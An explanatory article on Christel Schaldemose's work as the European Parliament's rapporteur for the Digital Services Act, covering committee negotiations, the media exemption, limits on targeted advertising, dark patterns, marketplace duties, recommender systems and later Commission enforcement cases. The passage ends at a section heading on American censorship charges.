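# Christel Schaldemose as the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Digital Services Act

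## The law, the rapporteur's job and Parliament's mandate of January 2022

Christel Schaldemose is a Danish Social Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2006. As a member of its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), she was Parliament's rapporteur for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which meant that she drafted Parliament's position on the proposed law and led its negotiating team. The DSA, formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, sets the duties of online intermediaries such as internet providers, hosting companies, social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, and Parliament and the national governments agreed on a text in April 2022.

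### From the e-Commerce Directive to the DSA

The DSA builds on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which centres on a liability exemption known as the "safe harbour". According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ready to dive into debate on Digital Services Act*, a company that only stores what its users upload is not responsible for illegal material among it, provided that it removes the material after someone reports it. For example, if a trader advertises counterfeit handbags on a marketplace, the marketplace is not liable for the advert as long as it doesn't know about it. Once the brand's owner sends a notice, the marketplace has to take the advert down or risk being held liable in court. The directive also barred governments from ordering platforms to monitor everything their users post.

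The directive had no common rules on what a notice should contain or how a user could contest a removal, and it did not address the software that selects what people see. The DSA keeps the liability exemption and adds duties that apply whether or not a company is liable for a particular post.

These duties depend on the type and size of the service. Every intermediary has to publish clear terms and conditions. Hosting services must also run a notice system, and online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, must handle complaints as well. The heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (roughly a tenth of the population). They have to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, for instance to elections or public health, and pay for independent audits. The reasoning is that a fault in a service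 of that size reaches tens of millions of people, while a small firm could not afford the audits.

In the plenary debate of 19 January 2022, Thierry Breton, one of the two commissioners in charge of the proposal, compared the arrangement to the prudential rules for banks (verbatim record in the European Parliament's *Πράξη για τις ψηφιακές υπηρεσίες (συζήτηση)*, 2022). He said these platforms could face fines of up to 6% of annual turnover and, for serious and repeated breaches, temporary exclusion from the EU market.

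### What a rapporteur can decide

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission writes the proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then each draft their own amendments, and the law passes only if both adopt the same text. In practice, their negotiators settle the differences in trilogues, closed meetings that the Commission also attends. Parliament therefore first needs a mandate, which is an amended text that its negotiators can defend.

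The rapporteur has influence over that text. She writes the first draft, which other members then amend. She also chairs the talks with the shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file for the other political groups, and proposes compromise amendments to replace the many competing ones. Later she speaks for Parliament in the trilogues.

The rapporteur cannot impose her position, though. In IMCO Schaldemose had one vote, and her group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), had nine of the 45 in the final committee vote. The roll calls in the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 13 december 2021* (2021) show that she lost several votes. Compromise amendment 16 failed by 25 to 20. She voted for it with the S&D, the Greens, The Left and most of the far-right ID group, but the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the conservative ECR all voted against. On an amendment from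 the Legal Affairs Committee she was in a minority of 14, and five of the nine S&D members voted the other way. She and her whole group also joined the majority that rejected amendment 147 by 32 to 8. Its number comes from her draft report, so it was almost certainly her own proposal, and they presumably rejected it because a compromise had replaced it.

Accounts differ on whether she received the file in 2020 or 2021. The Commission tabled the proposal on 15 December 2020, according to a Danish government note to the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, so a formal appointment in 2020 would have to fall in the last two weeks of that year. Her work on the text dates from 2021 either way. Some of the confusion may come from an earlier IMCO report, adopted in 2020, with recommendations for the future law. The rapporteur for that report was Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of her group, according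 to the European Parliament's *MEPs spell out their priorities for the Digital Services Act*.

### The draft report of May 2021

Schaldemose's draft report of 28 May 2021 (European Parliament, 2021) contained 182 amendments. It stated the principle that "what is illegal offline should also be illegal online". She welcomed the Commission's proposal but thought that a single set of rules for all services failed to deal with illegal products on marketplaces, so she asked for stricter consumer protection there. She thought targeted advertising had "spiralled out of control" and wrote that transparency alone could not solve the problems. She made a similar argument about the systems that recommend content. She also wanted the platform duties to apply to micro and small firms, with one exception, arguing that consumer law makes no distinction by size.

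The slogan was in the 2020 recommendations under Agius Saliba before Schaldemose used it, and the Council later used it too. The disagreement was over the extent of the new obligations it justified.

An annex to the draft names 56 organisations and people who gave her input. They include Amazon, Facebook, Google, TikTok, Alibaba and Zalando, as well as the consumer federation BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi, the campaign group Avaaz and Wikimedia. Among the public bodies are the Danish business ministry, the German justice ministry, the French and Dutch representations in Brussels and the US Mission to the EU. The list, which was voluntary, gives only names, without dates or subjects. It is good evidence of who had access to her, but it doesn't show who persuaded her.

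### Building the mandate

Seven other committees gave opinions: Industry, Legal Affairs, Civil Liberties, Economic Affairs, Transport, Culture, and Women's Rights. The first three were associated committees, which gave them a stronger role. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party who wrote the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, recalled in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)* that he sat in on IMCO's shadow meetings and later the trilogues.

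Divisions were already visible when IMCO first debated the draft on 21 June 2021. Agence Europe's *DSA/DMA, MEPs discuss definition of ‘gatekeepers’ and fight against targeted advertising* reported that Arba Kokalari, the Swedish shadow rapporteur for the EPP, feared rules that only the digital giants could cope with. She wanted faster removal of illegal content, protection of free speech and one rulebook instead of 27. Adam Bielan, the Polish shadow rapporteur for the ECR, also worried about small businesses. Dita Charanzová of Czechia spoke for Renew, which wanted room for start-ups to grow and made a ban on manipulative design one of its priorities.

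Alexandra Geese, the German shadow rapporteur for the Greens, wanted to end surveillance-based advertising and open the platforms' data to independent researchers. Martin Schirdewan, the German shadow for The Left, wanted strict limits on advertising. Parltrack's *Activities of Martin SCHIRDEWAN related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists 125 amendments from him. Alessandra Basso, the Italian shadow for ID, was mainly worried that platforms would remove lawful speech.

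Buri (2022) reports in *The European Parliament IMCO Committee’s compromise text on the DSA* that members tabled almost 3,000 amendments. IMCO's own numbering stops at 2,297, so the larger figure presumably includes amendments from other committees.

The bargaining moved the text away from Schaldemose's draft on small firms, for example. She had wanted to bring them under the platform duties. Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, had argued in June for exemptions on request, with Wikipedia as her example. The committee's text ended up further from Schaldemose's goal than the Commission's proposal had been. It kept the Commission's exemption for micro and small enterprises and, as Buri noted, also let medium-sized firms and non-profit services apply for a waiver.

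IMCO adopted the report on 14 December 2021 by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. Every EPP, Renew, S&D and Green member who voted supported it, as did three of the four ECR members. The votes against came from both the left and the right: The Left's two members, three ID members, one ECR member and one independent.

Eurocadres, a trade union body for professionals and managers, counted 136 further amendments for the January plenary. Some passed, including limits on advertising and a provision on using services anonymously. On 20 January 2022 Parliament adopted the amended text by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions. It then sent the file back to IMCO for negotiations, leaving its first reading open so that it could later vote on the negotiated text.

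### The media exemption

One of the longer fights was over the press, as publishers and broadcasters complained that platforms removed or restricted lawful journalism under their own terms and conditions. In autumn 2021 the Legal Affairs Committee proposed a clause that would have stopped platforms such as YouTube or TikTok from interfering with content from newspapers, broadcasters or online blogs (Jaursch, 2021, *No Content Moderation for Media Publishers?*). The Culture and Industry committees also favoured protecting the media, according to ENPA, the newspaper publishers' association.

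Opponents answered that nobody could say who counts as media, so a clause that shielded newspapers would also shield propaganda sites that call themselves newspapers. EU DisinfoLab (2021), a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, published a letter on 5 November in which journalists, fact-checkers and researchers asked IMCO to reject the idea. Three days later Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who had leaked its internal research, warned Parliament that "every modern disinformation campaign will exploit news media channels on digital platforms".

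On 23 November Schaldemose presented new compromise proposals to the other negotiators in a three-hour meeting, which she later called productive and constructive, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2021). The negotiators dropped the exemption at that meeting. Every group except the S&D refused to include it, EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 30/11/2021* (2021) reported.

The publishers then went to the plenary, where members from several groups tabled two amendments. The full texts are in News Media Europe's *The Digital Services Act must safeguard freedom of expression online* (2022), a joint press release from the trade bodies of the media sector:

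- Amendment 511 changed recital 38, a paragraph of the preamble. Platforms would have had to inform the media promptly of any moderation measure and let them challenge it *before* it took effect.
- Amendment 513 changed Article 12 of the proposal, on terms and conditions. Platforms would have to respect freedom of expression, media freedom and pluralism, and the rules that apply to the media in the EU.

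The signatories denied that this was an exemption. Wouter Gekiere of the European Broadcasting Union gave the example of platforms that set their own age limits on editorial content that national law already regulates. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council argued that an algorithm cannot tell a terrorist's video from a news report that uses the same footage. Her point about automated moderation is fair, but it does not resolve the objection about definitions, since neither amendment defined "the media".

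Parliament rejected amendment 511 and adopted 513, and both camps claimed success. In the EBU's *European Parliament makes platforms recognize media freedom* (2022), Gekiere praised Parliament's "great leadership", while the press publishers called the new clause better than nothing. The campaigners announced their own victory in EU DisinfoLab's *Digital Services Act Passes without a Media Exemption*. Yet before the vote, in a text now included in EU DisinfoLab's *The media exemption is now in the EUROPEAN MEDIA FREEDOM ACT*, they had described both amendments as a de facto exemption. The publishers arguably did better than the campaigners' headline suggests, because amendment 513 was in an article, which is binding, whereas a recital only guides interpretation. But they lost the concrete part, the right to object in advance. The final DSA is weaker still, since its Article 14(4) only requires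 platforms to apply their terms with "due regard" to media freedom.

Schaldemose's record suggests that she most likely favoured some protection for the media all along and gave it up in 2021 because she had no majority for it. Her group was the only one that wanted the exemption in November, and her draft report had proposed that platforms rank information of public interest highly. But the text she took to the plenary left the exemption out, and she did not raise the matter in her opening speech. Agence Europe's *European Media Freedom Act, “media privilege” fails to convince* reported that in September 2023 she openly supported a similar "media privilege" in the European Media Freedom Act, alongside that law's rapporteur, Sabine Verheyen.

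The Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024, gives recognised media a chance to reply before a very large platform suspends their content, much as amendment 511 had proposed. In June 2026, EU DisinfoLab (2026) was opposing another version of this idea in the debate on the EU's audiovisual media directive, still arguing that no one can define the "good" media.

### Verdicts on the mandate

The shadow rapporteurs who had negotiated the text mostly defended it. Kokalari said that it reflected her priorities "quite well", and Bielan approved of its "horizontal approach", meaning common rules for all kinds of service, as Rogal (2022) reported in *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*. Geese called the new limits on advertising that uses sensitive data "ground-breaking", though she had told the plenary two days earlier that Parliament should have gone further. Owen Bennett of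 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the access to information that the text would give researchers and oversight bodies.

Schaldemose told the plenary that she was incredibly proud of the agreement and that the DSA could become a new global gold standard. Breton called her work absolutely exceptional. The support of the EPP and ECR negotiators, who had objected to parts of her draft, is better evidence that she handled the file well than Breton's praise, because commissioners routinely thank rapporteurs on such occasions.

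Much of the criticism inside Parliament came from the other committees. Verheyen, a German EPP member who had written the Culture Committee's opinion, complained that IMCO had not properly considered it, and told the plenary that offering media online was not like buying socks. Geoffroy Didier, the French EPP member who had written the Legal Affairs opinion, shared her concern for the media, but his main complaint in the debate was that the text did not go far enough against hate, harassment and illegal trade. Basso, by contrast, called the DSA "a wasted opportunity" that would let platforms decide arbitrarily whether to remove legal content.

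Breyer was disappointed for another reason. Parliament had made far-reaching demands on privacy and civil liberties in 2020, but after the committee vote he spoke of "a bark without a bite", as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal* reported. Buri similarly found the committee's text on tracking-based advertising far less ambitious than Parliament's resolutions of October 2020.

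CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies that is also on Schaldemose's input list, congratulated members on a "delicate compromise" but objected to much of what they had added. Part of its complaint was that no EU body had assessed how the last-minute limits on personalised advertising, or a new duty on all intermediaries to verify their business users, would affect the thousands of companies concerned. It asked the negotiators to reconsider both measures in the trilogues.

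## Targeted advertising and manipulative design

Schaldemose first proposed that services get each user's permission before showing them targeted adverts. Parliament instead banned a few kinds of targeting outright and left the rest to existing privacy law. CCIA Europe wanted the negotiators to reconsider these limits. Parliament also adopted a rule against "dark patterns", interface designs that steer or trick people into choices they would not otherwise make. Such designs can undermine a right to refuse tracking, for example by letting users agree in one click but requiring six to refuse.

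### Advertising off by default

The Commission's proposal dealt with advertising mainly through transparency. Its Article 24 would have required platforms to tell users that they were looking at an advert, on whose behalf it appeared and roughly why they were seeing it. In her draft report, published in May 2021, Schaldemose moved these duties to a new Article 13c and extended them to all intermediary services. She wanted services to name whoever paid for an advert. She also added a uniform label, because users often fail to recognise adverts, especially when an influencer is promoting the product. Very large platforms would also have to record in their public advert archives whether an advertiser had excluded particular groups of people. Article 39 of the final law includes a version of this last proposal.

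Her more ambitious proposal was Article 13d of the draft. Services could not, "by default", show people targeted advertising without their "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous consent". Services would also have to explain what the user's data was worth and take extra care when asking vulnerable consumers for consent.

The article on targeted advertising is clearly an opt-in, since a user who does nothing gets no targeted adverts, but there has been some confusion about this. In her explanatory statement, Schaldemose wrote that targeted advertising should be "set off by default" and that consumers should be able to "easily opt-out". Perhaps she meant that people who had agreed could later change their minds. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 praised "profiling only as an opt-in" in its *Digital Services Act* (2021), but that remark was about Article 24a of her draft, which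 covered recommender systems. The two articles define consent in the same words, so both can be read as opt-ins.

Article 13d would have gone beyond the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by making consent the only ground for processing personal data for targeted advertising. The GDPR also lets companies rely on other grounds, such as having a "legitimate interest" in the processing. Schaldemose's proposal would not have banned targeted advertising, since platforms could still have targeted anyone who consented. It would have prohibited the use of even sensitive data only where the processing was "disproportionate".

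### From the committee to the plenary

IMCO dropped the default, and the report that the European Parliament (2021) published after the committee vote referred back to the GDPR's rules on consent. It added that platforms must tell users how they make money from their data, and must make refusing consent no harder than giving it. Its one prohibition, in amendment 289, barred platforms from using minors' data for direct marketing, profiling or behaviourally targeted advertising.

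In October 2020 Parliament called for a "phase out, leading to a prohibition" of adverts based on tracking. Buri noted that the EU's data protection supervisor and data protection board had since recommended much the same, but that the members and campaigners who wanted a ban had failed to get one from IMCO.

The Tracking-free Ads Coalition, a cross-party group of members who wanted to ban targeted advertising, tried again in the plenary. Its bid for a total ban failed and it settled for a compromise, according to the news report extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act following last-minute legislative amendments* (2022). The compromise became amendment 500 in the mandate that the European Parliament (2022) adopted. It prohibited targeting techniques that "process, reveal or infer" either of two kinds of data in order to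 display adverts:

- any personal data of minors;
- the GDPR's "special categories" of data about anyone, such as health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

Even if a social network has never asked its users about their religion, it can often guess it from the pages they follow. Because amendment 500 included the word "infer", the network could not have used that guess to choose their adverts.

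Members approved this ban overwhelmingly (Meyer, 2022, *European lawmakers vote to ban online advertising based on sensitive information*). Amendment 499 passed much more narrowly, by 329 votes to 303 with 60 abstentions. It required platforms to offer "other fair and reasonable options" to people who refused to have their data used for advertising. Platforms could therefore no longer lock these people out, a practice known as a tracking wall. The European Parliament's summary, *Digital Services Act* (2022), gave adverts without tracking as one such option.

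Naomi Hirst of the campaign group Global Witness called the vote "the beginning of the end for Big Tech's toxic business model". Jan Penfrat of EDRi would have preferred a full ban, but called the limits on sensitive data and dark patterns "the next-best thing", EUbusiness reported.

The advertising trade body IAB Europe (2022) objected most strongly to the access rule. It argued that people who could refuse tracking and still use the whole service would be free riders, since advertising pays for it. This is a reasonable worry for a small publisher, but amendment 499 applied to platforms and did not require them to drop advertising or offer everything for free. IAB Europe also complained that the new rules overlapped with the GDPR and consumer law, and this argument was more successful in the trilogues.

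### Article 13a and the repeated pop-up

Schaldemose's draft mentioned dark patterns in connection with recommender systems. (It also had an Article 13a, but that was about displaying the identity of business users.) The Article 13a in the mandate came out of the committee negotiations, and the plenary left it unchanged. It barred all intermediary services from using their interfaces to impair people's ability to make a "free, autonomous and informed decision or choice". It then listed five practices that they had to avoid:

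- making one consent option more prominent than the other;
- asking again for consent to data processing after the user has refused it;
- urging users to change a setting they have already chosen;
- making it significantly harder to leave a service than to join it;
- asking for consent when the user's browser or device already signals an objection.

The second item on the list would have banned a video app, for example, from showing users the same tracking pop-up day after day until they pressed "accept", even though they had already refused. The first would have banned making the "accept" button large and blue while the "refuse" button was small and grey. The Commission could have updated the list later without a new law.

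Conservative members got a separate vote on the article in the plenary but failed to delete it. IAB Europe objected mainly to the last item. It argued that if a user had ticked a box in the browser, no website could ever ask for consent, even for a legitimate purpose. It said this would give more power to browser and operating system makers and hurt small publishers most.

The S&D Group claimed credit for both provisions in *With the Digital Services Act, S&Ds put an end to tracking minors*, which it issued between the plenary vote and the first trilogue. In it, Schaldemose said that "from now on" companies could no longer "harvest data from minors for commercial purposes". She also listed the dark-pattern ban among her group's main achievements and gave cookie pop-ups as an example.

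"From now on" was premature, because the mandate was only an opening position. Others also deserve more credit than the statement suggests. Article 13d of her draft had no separate rule for minors, Renew had named manipulative design as a priority in June 2021, and the sensitive-data ban came from the coalition. Schaldemose argued that transparency alone was not enough, and later defended her colleagues' additions against the governments.

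### What the governments accepted

On 1 March 2022, 72 civil society organisations asked the governments to accept Article 13a and the stronger Article 24. Their *Open letter* (Amnesty International, 2022) recommended contextual advertising, which depends on the page's content rather than on who is reading it.

Parliament and the Council had not agreed on targeted advertising to minors or on dark patterns by 20 April, two days before the final trilogue. According to Agence Europe's *Christel Schaldemose leaves door open to European Parliament/EU Council agreement*, Parliament was defending a default ban on targeted advertising to minors, while the Council preferred to let platforms take "appropriate measures" to protect them. On dark patterns, the French presidency was working on a rule against interfaces that "deliberately" mislead or manipulate users, which would have forced regulators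 to prove intent. Schaldemose told IMCO that she was still waiting for the Council to move.

The final law's rules on minors draw on both the Council's and Parliament's positions. Article 28(1) requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" for a high level of privacy, safety and security. This resembles the Council's approach, but its aims come from paragraph 3 of Parliament's Article 13a. Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with a user's personal data when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Given what the Council was offering in April, the ban is a success for Schaldemose's negotiating team.

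For adults, Article 26(3) bans adverts based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. The final law does not restore the opt-in from Schaldemose's draft, and it omits amendment 499 on access for people who refuse tracking.

Both bans apply only to online platforms, and micro and small firms are exempt unless their platform is very large. Most targeted advertising therefore remains legal under the DSA. For example, a social network can still profile a 40-year-old woman from the running clubs she follows and sell a shoe company the chance to reach her, but it cannot profile her as a diabetic and sell a drug company the same access. Neither ban covers a newspaper's website, because the site publishes its own articles rather than its users' posts, though the GDPR still applies there.

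### Article 25 and its exclusion

Article 25 is the final article on dark patterns, and Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025) gives its text. The article uses the French presidency's verbs, so platforms may not "design, organise or operate" interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "deliberately" was dropped, which favours Parliament. But the article covers only online platforms, and the list of banned practices was dropped too. The Commission *may* issue guidelines on three of those practices: prominence, repeated requests and difficult cancellation.

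The most important change is in paragraph 2, which exempts practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU law against misleading and aggressive selling, from the prohibition.

The video app's pop-up asks for consent to process personal data, which the GDPR covers, so Article 25 does not apply. The pop-up may still be illegal, but a data protection authority has to deal with it. The exclusion therefore leaves the most familiar dark pattern to a weaker enforcer. Meyer pointed out that many GDPR cases against large technology companies go through Ireland's under-resourced authority, while the Commission itself enforces the DSA against the largest platforms.

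Parliament's press release of July 2022, copied in ComplexDiscovery's *Digital Services Landmark Rules Adopted European Parliament* (2022), nevertheless announced that the law would prohibit dark patterns. On the same day, Global Witness' *Brussels takes on Big Tech* called the change a "wholesale gutting" and the provision "entirely redundant". Breyer listed the lack of an "effective prohibition" among the losses. Both critics were right about cookie banners, the example Schaldemose had used in January.

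Calling the provision "entirely redundant" is an overstatement, because plenty of manipulative design involves neither a request for data nor a sale. A platform might, for instance, place the button for reporting illegal content four menus deep. How much the provision still applies to depends partly on whether "covered" means every practice within the scope of the other two laws or only those they forbid.

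Both critics also thought the negotiators had weakened the limits on advertising. Breyer wrote that they had "watered down" the ban on micro-targeting to one on profiling with sensitive data. Global Witness said this gave companies leeway. For example, a charity could upload a list of its members with a particular illness and ask a platform to find their accounts. The platform would use health data, but it would only match names, which is arguably not profiling. Amendment 500 would have covered this more clearly.

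Global Witness was also angry that the limits did not reach news websites or the adverts that Google places on other companies' sites, and it blamed industry lobbying. The mandate was unclear on this point, because amendment 500 didn't specify who it applied to but was in an article about online platforms. Schaldemose's draft might have covered more of Google's business, because it applied to all intermediary services, and in justifying another article she had named advertising networks among the services she wanted to include.

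Breyer slightly overstated the law's protection of minors. He counted as a win that platforms "shall not present advertising to known minors", but Article 28(2) only stops them from choosing adverts by profiling the child. They may still show a 14-year-old an advert for football boots next to a football video. The S&D's claim about harvesting was also too broad, since the article does not forbid platforms to collect the data.

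### The rules in practice

The DSA has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The Commission adopted its first non-compliance decision on 5 December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million. One of the three breaches was of Article 25. X's blue checkmark once meant that the company had checked who was behind a prominent account. Under Elon Musk's ownership, anyone could buy one, and the Commission found that calling such accounts "verified" deceived other users about who they were dealing with.

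The decision is the best evidence so far that Article 25 has some force despite its exclusion. But it doesn't help with consent pop-ups, and it is not yet final because X challenged it before the EU's General Court in early 2026.

Another breach concerned X's archive of adverts. The Commission found that it was slow and difficult to use, and left out essential information such as an advert's content and who had paid for it. The duty to keep an archive comes from the Commission's own proposal. The third breach concerned researchers' access to data. The fine was therefore not for breaking the bans on profiling minors or using sensitive data, which were Parliament's main additions on advertising.

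The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, gave those bans some support in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in final form in September 2026. The board says the ban on profiling with sensitive data applies even where a platform has a valid legal basis under the GDPR and qualifies for one of its exceptions, so a platform cannot get around Article 26(3) by asking for explicit consent. On this narrow point, the final law is stricter than Schaldemose's opt-in, which would have let users agree.

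The guidelines also address how platforms can tell users' ages, a practical problem with the ban on showing minors profiled adverts. The board accepts that Article 28 can justify processing personal data for this purpose if the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it wants platforms to avoid age checks that reveal exactly who a user is, and to avoid storing users' ages permanently on the basis of Article 28 alone. This protects adults' privacy, but it probably also means some teenagers will pass as adults and get profiled adverts.

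Companies and NGOs remain divided. The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to its draft. Eighteen came from companies and business associations, which focused on automated decisions, advertising restrictions and age checks. The five NGOs that responded wanted stricter rules on profiling and on protecting minors.

The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, published on 29 October 2026, assessed the advertising market as a whole. It concluded that the DSA had not yet made clear how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from harming users and society. It recommended filling gaps in EU law to give users more control, which is close to what Schaldemose had asked for in 2021.

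## Online marketplaces and accountability for algorithms

Schaldemose's draft report proposed narrowing the liability exemption for online marketplaces, although its proposals on advertising left the exemption unchanged. A marketplace would lose the exemption when a trader from outside the EU used it to sell a product and no business inside the EU was responsible for the product's safety.

### An unsafe toy

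Suppose a trader in Shenzhen sells a set of magnetic balls through a marketplace for €8, and a child in Aarhus swallows two of them. If the parents had bought the set in a local shop, they could have sought compensation from the shop or the importer. But the trader shipped this set directly from China, so there is no importer, and a Danish judgment against the trader may be impossible to enforce.

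Under the Commission's proposal, the marketplace would not have been liable as long as it didn't know about the danger. The main exception was for marketplaces whose presentation of a product led the average consumer to think they were selling it themselves. Under Schaldemose's draft, the marketplace could not have relied on this exemption at all. The parents would still have had to win their case under Danish law, because losing the exemption does not by itself make a company liable. But the marketplace would have had a strong reason to turn such traders away before any accident happened. However, marketplaces would also have carried the risk for millions of products they never handle, and they might have shut out honest small sellers.

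Parliament's mandate dropped this rule and relied on checks instead, including the duty on all intermediaries to verify their business users. The final law confines that duty to marketplaces, with the same exemption for small firms as in the advertising bans. Its main requirements are in three articles:

- Article 30: before a trader can sell, the marketplace must collect its name, contact details, proof of identity and payment account, and make "best efforts" to check that the information is reliable.
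- Article 31: the marketplace must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list the products on offer as illegal.
- Article 32: if the marketplace learns that a product was illegal, it must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months, and explain who sold it and how they can seek redress.

The Commission's proposal already included the identity checks. Parliament pushed for stricter duties, but the governments had also asked for more in their position of November 2021, so both share credit for the stricter duties.

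These articles would do little for the parents in Aarhus. The random check compares listings with a database and doesn't test the toy, so it would miss the magnets if no authority had reported them yet. After the accident, the parents would get a message that names the same trader in Shenzhen. Article 54 lets them claim compensation from the marketplace if it caused the harm by breaking its own duties, but that is hard to prove.

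The Product Liability Directive of 2024 fills part of the gap for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from a marketplace when nobody in the EU can be held liable for a defective product. This applies only if the marketplace presented the product as its own, a condition that Schaldemose's proposal did not include.

### The fines for Temu and AliExpress

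The Commission has since fined two Chinese marketplaces. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). On 20 July it fined AliExpress €550 million, then the largest fine under the DSA, for not doing enough against unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in product safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who announced the AliExpress fine, was responsible for the Industry Committee's opinion on the DSA as a member of Parliament in 2021.

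On 26 October the Commission accepted an action plan from Temu. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists the company's promises, including a risk analysis tailored to its platform, "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures work, and a study of whether its recommender systems help spread illegal goods.

Three weeks later, the Commission issued a new preliminary finding against Temu. The plan was largely about assessing risks, whereas this finding is about reducing them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticises weak product checks and content moderation, and ineffective penalties for traders. Temu asks for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports it gets, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental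 fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk but does not prioritise them for physical checks. If the Commission confirms the finding, Temu could face another fine.

These cases are based on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which was in the Commission's original proposal, rather than on the marketplace articles that Parliament helped to strengthen. The fines give the largest marketplaces some of the incentive that Schaldemose wanted to create through liability, but the money goes to the EU budget and does not compensate an injured child's family.

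### Who controls the feed

Schaldemose also wanted to change recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what people see. Her draft would have required every online platform to turn profiling off by default. A video app, for example, might have shown new users the most recent or most popular videos until they asked for a personalised feed. Platforms would also have had to rank information of public interest highly, and the Commission would have assessed their algorithms.

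The Commission had proposed only that very large platforms explain the main criteria behind their rankings and offer at least one option without profiling. The mandate extended the duty to explain to other platforms but dropped Schaldemose's proposal to turn profiling off by default. The final law does the same. Article 27 contains the general duty to explain, and Article 38 requires very large services to offer one option without profiling for each recommender system. Users who do not change their settings therefore still get the profiled feed.

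The final law has no general duty to promote information of public interest. Such a duty would have raised the same problem as the media exemption, since somebody would have had to decide what qualifies. The Commission can demand access to a very large service's algorithms and an explanation of how they work, but it does not have to assess every algorithm.

Schaldemose has nevertheless claimed that the law regulates the core of the platforms' business model. Describing that model at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 26 February 2025, she said that some algorithms spread posts further "the more rude you are" (CSIS, *EU's Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator*, 2025). Her claim is fair in that very large services must now examine how their algorithms affect people. But they may still profile their users, rank posts by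 how long they hold people's attention, and sell adverts next to those posts.

### From a search for healthy food to anorexia

In Washington, Schaldemose explained the duties of very large services with an example from the debate that followed Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. In her example, a young person searches for healthy food and ends up in a "rabbit hole", where the platform shows them little except content about anorexia and self-injury.

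At least once a year, the company has to assess whether its service, including its recommender system, creates risks of this kind. It then has to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. For example, it might stop recommending one diet video after another to teenagers. Schaldemose stressed that platforms don't have to remove such posts unless they are illegal, but should not keep recommending them to young people.

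An independent auditor checks every year whether the company has met its duties. Researchers can apply for internal data to study the risk. The Commission can fine the company if it breaks the rules.

All these stages were in the Commission's proposal, including the limit on fines of 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament widened the range of risks that companies have to consider. In the Commission's version, harm to public health or to minors counted mainly when somebody intentionally manipulated the service, for instance with fake accounts. In Schaldemose's example, however, the recommender system is working as its makers intended. Parliament's mandate also covered risks from a service's normal operation, including "behavioural addictions" and harm to mental well-being. Article 34 of the final law covers serious harm to mental well-being, whether or not anyone manipulates the service. The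 article does not mention addiction, but recitals 81 and 83 refer to interface designs that may cause or encourage it.

The Commission's recent cases on addictive design depend on this broader idea of risk. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, which could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

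The closest match to Schaldemose's example is the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, of 6 November 2026. It describes how the app recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it, which would breach Articles 34 and 35. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds. None of these findings about addictive design or rabbit holes is final, and the companies can still contest them.

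The process is slow. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that two major Amnesty International studies had documented how TikTok's feed can draw children towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty published the earlier one in November 2023, three years before the Commission's finding. Dittmer wants clear, binding rules on design. Schaldemose's default would have been such a rule and would have applied to every platform from the start, whereas the Commission now has to build a case against each company about the effects of its feed.

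Researchers could speed this up by finding the harm themselves, but trade secrets may limit what data they can get. Under Article 40, a company can ask the national regulator to change a data request if the data would expose confidential information or weaken the security of its service. How TikTok's feed ranks videos is probably among the company's most valuable secrets, and it is also what a researcher would most like to see. The company must still propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides.

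### The American charge of censorship

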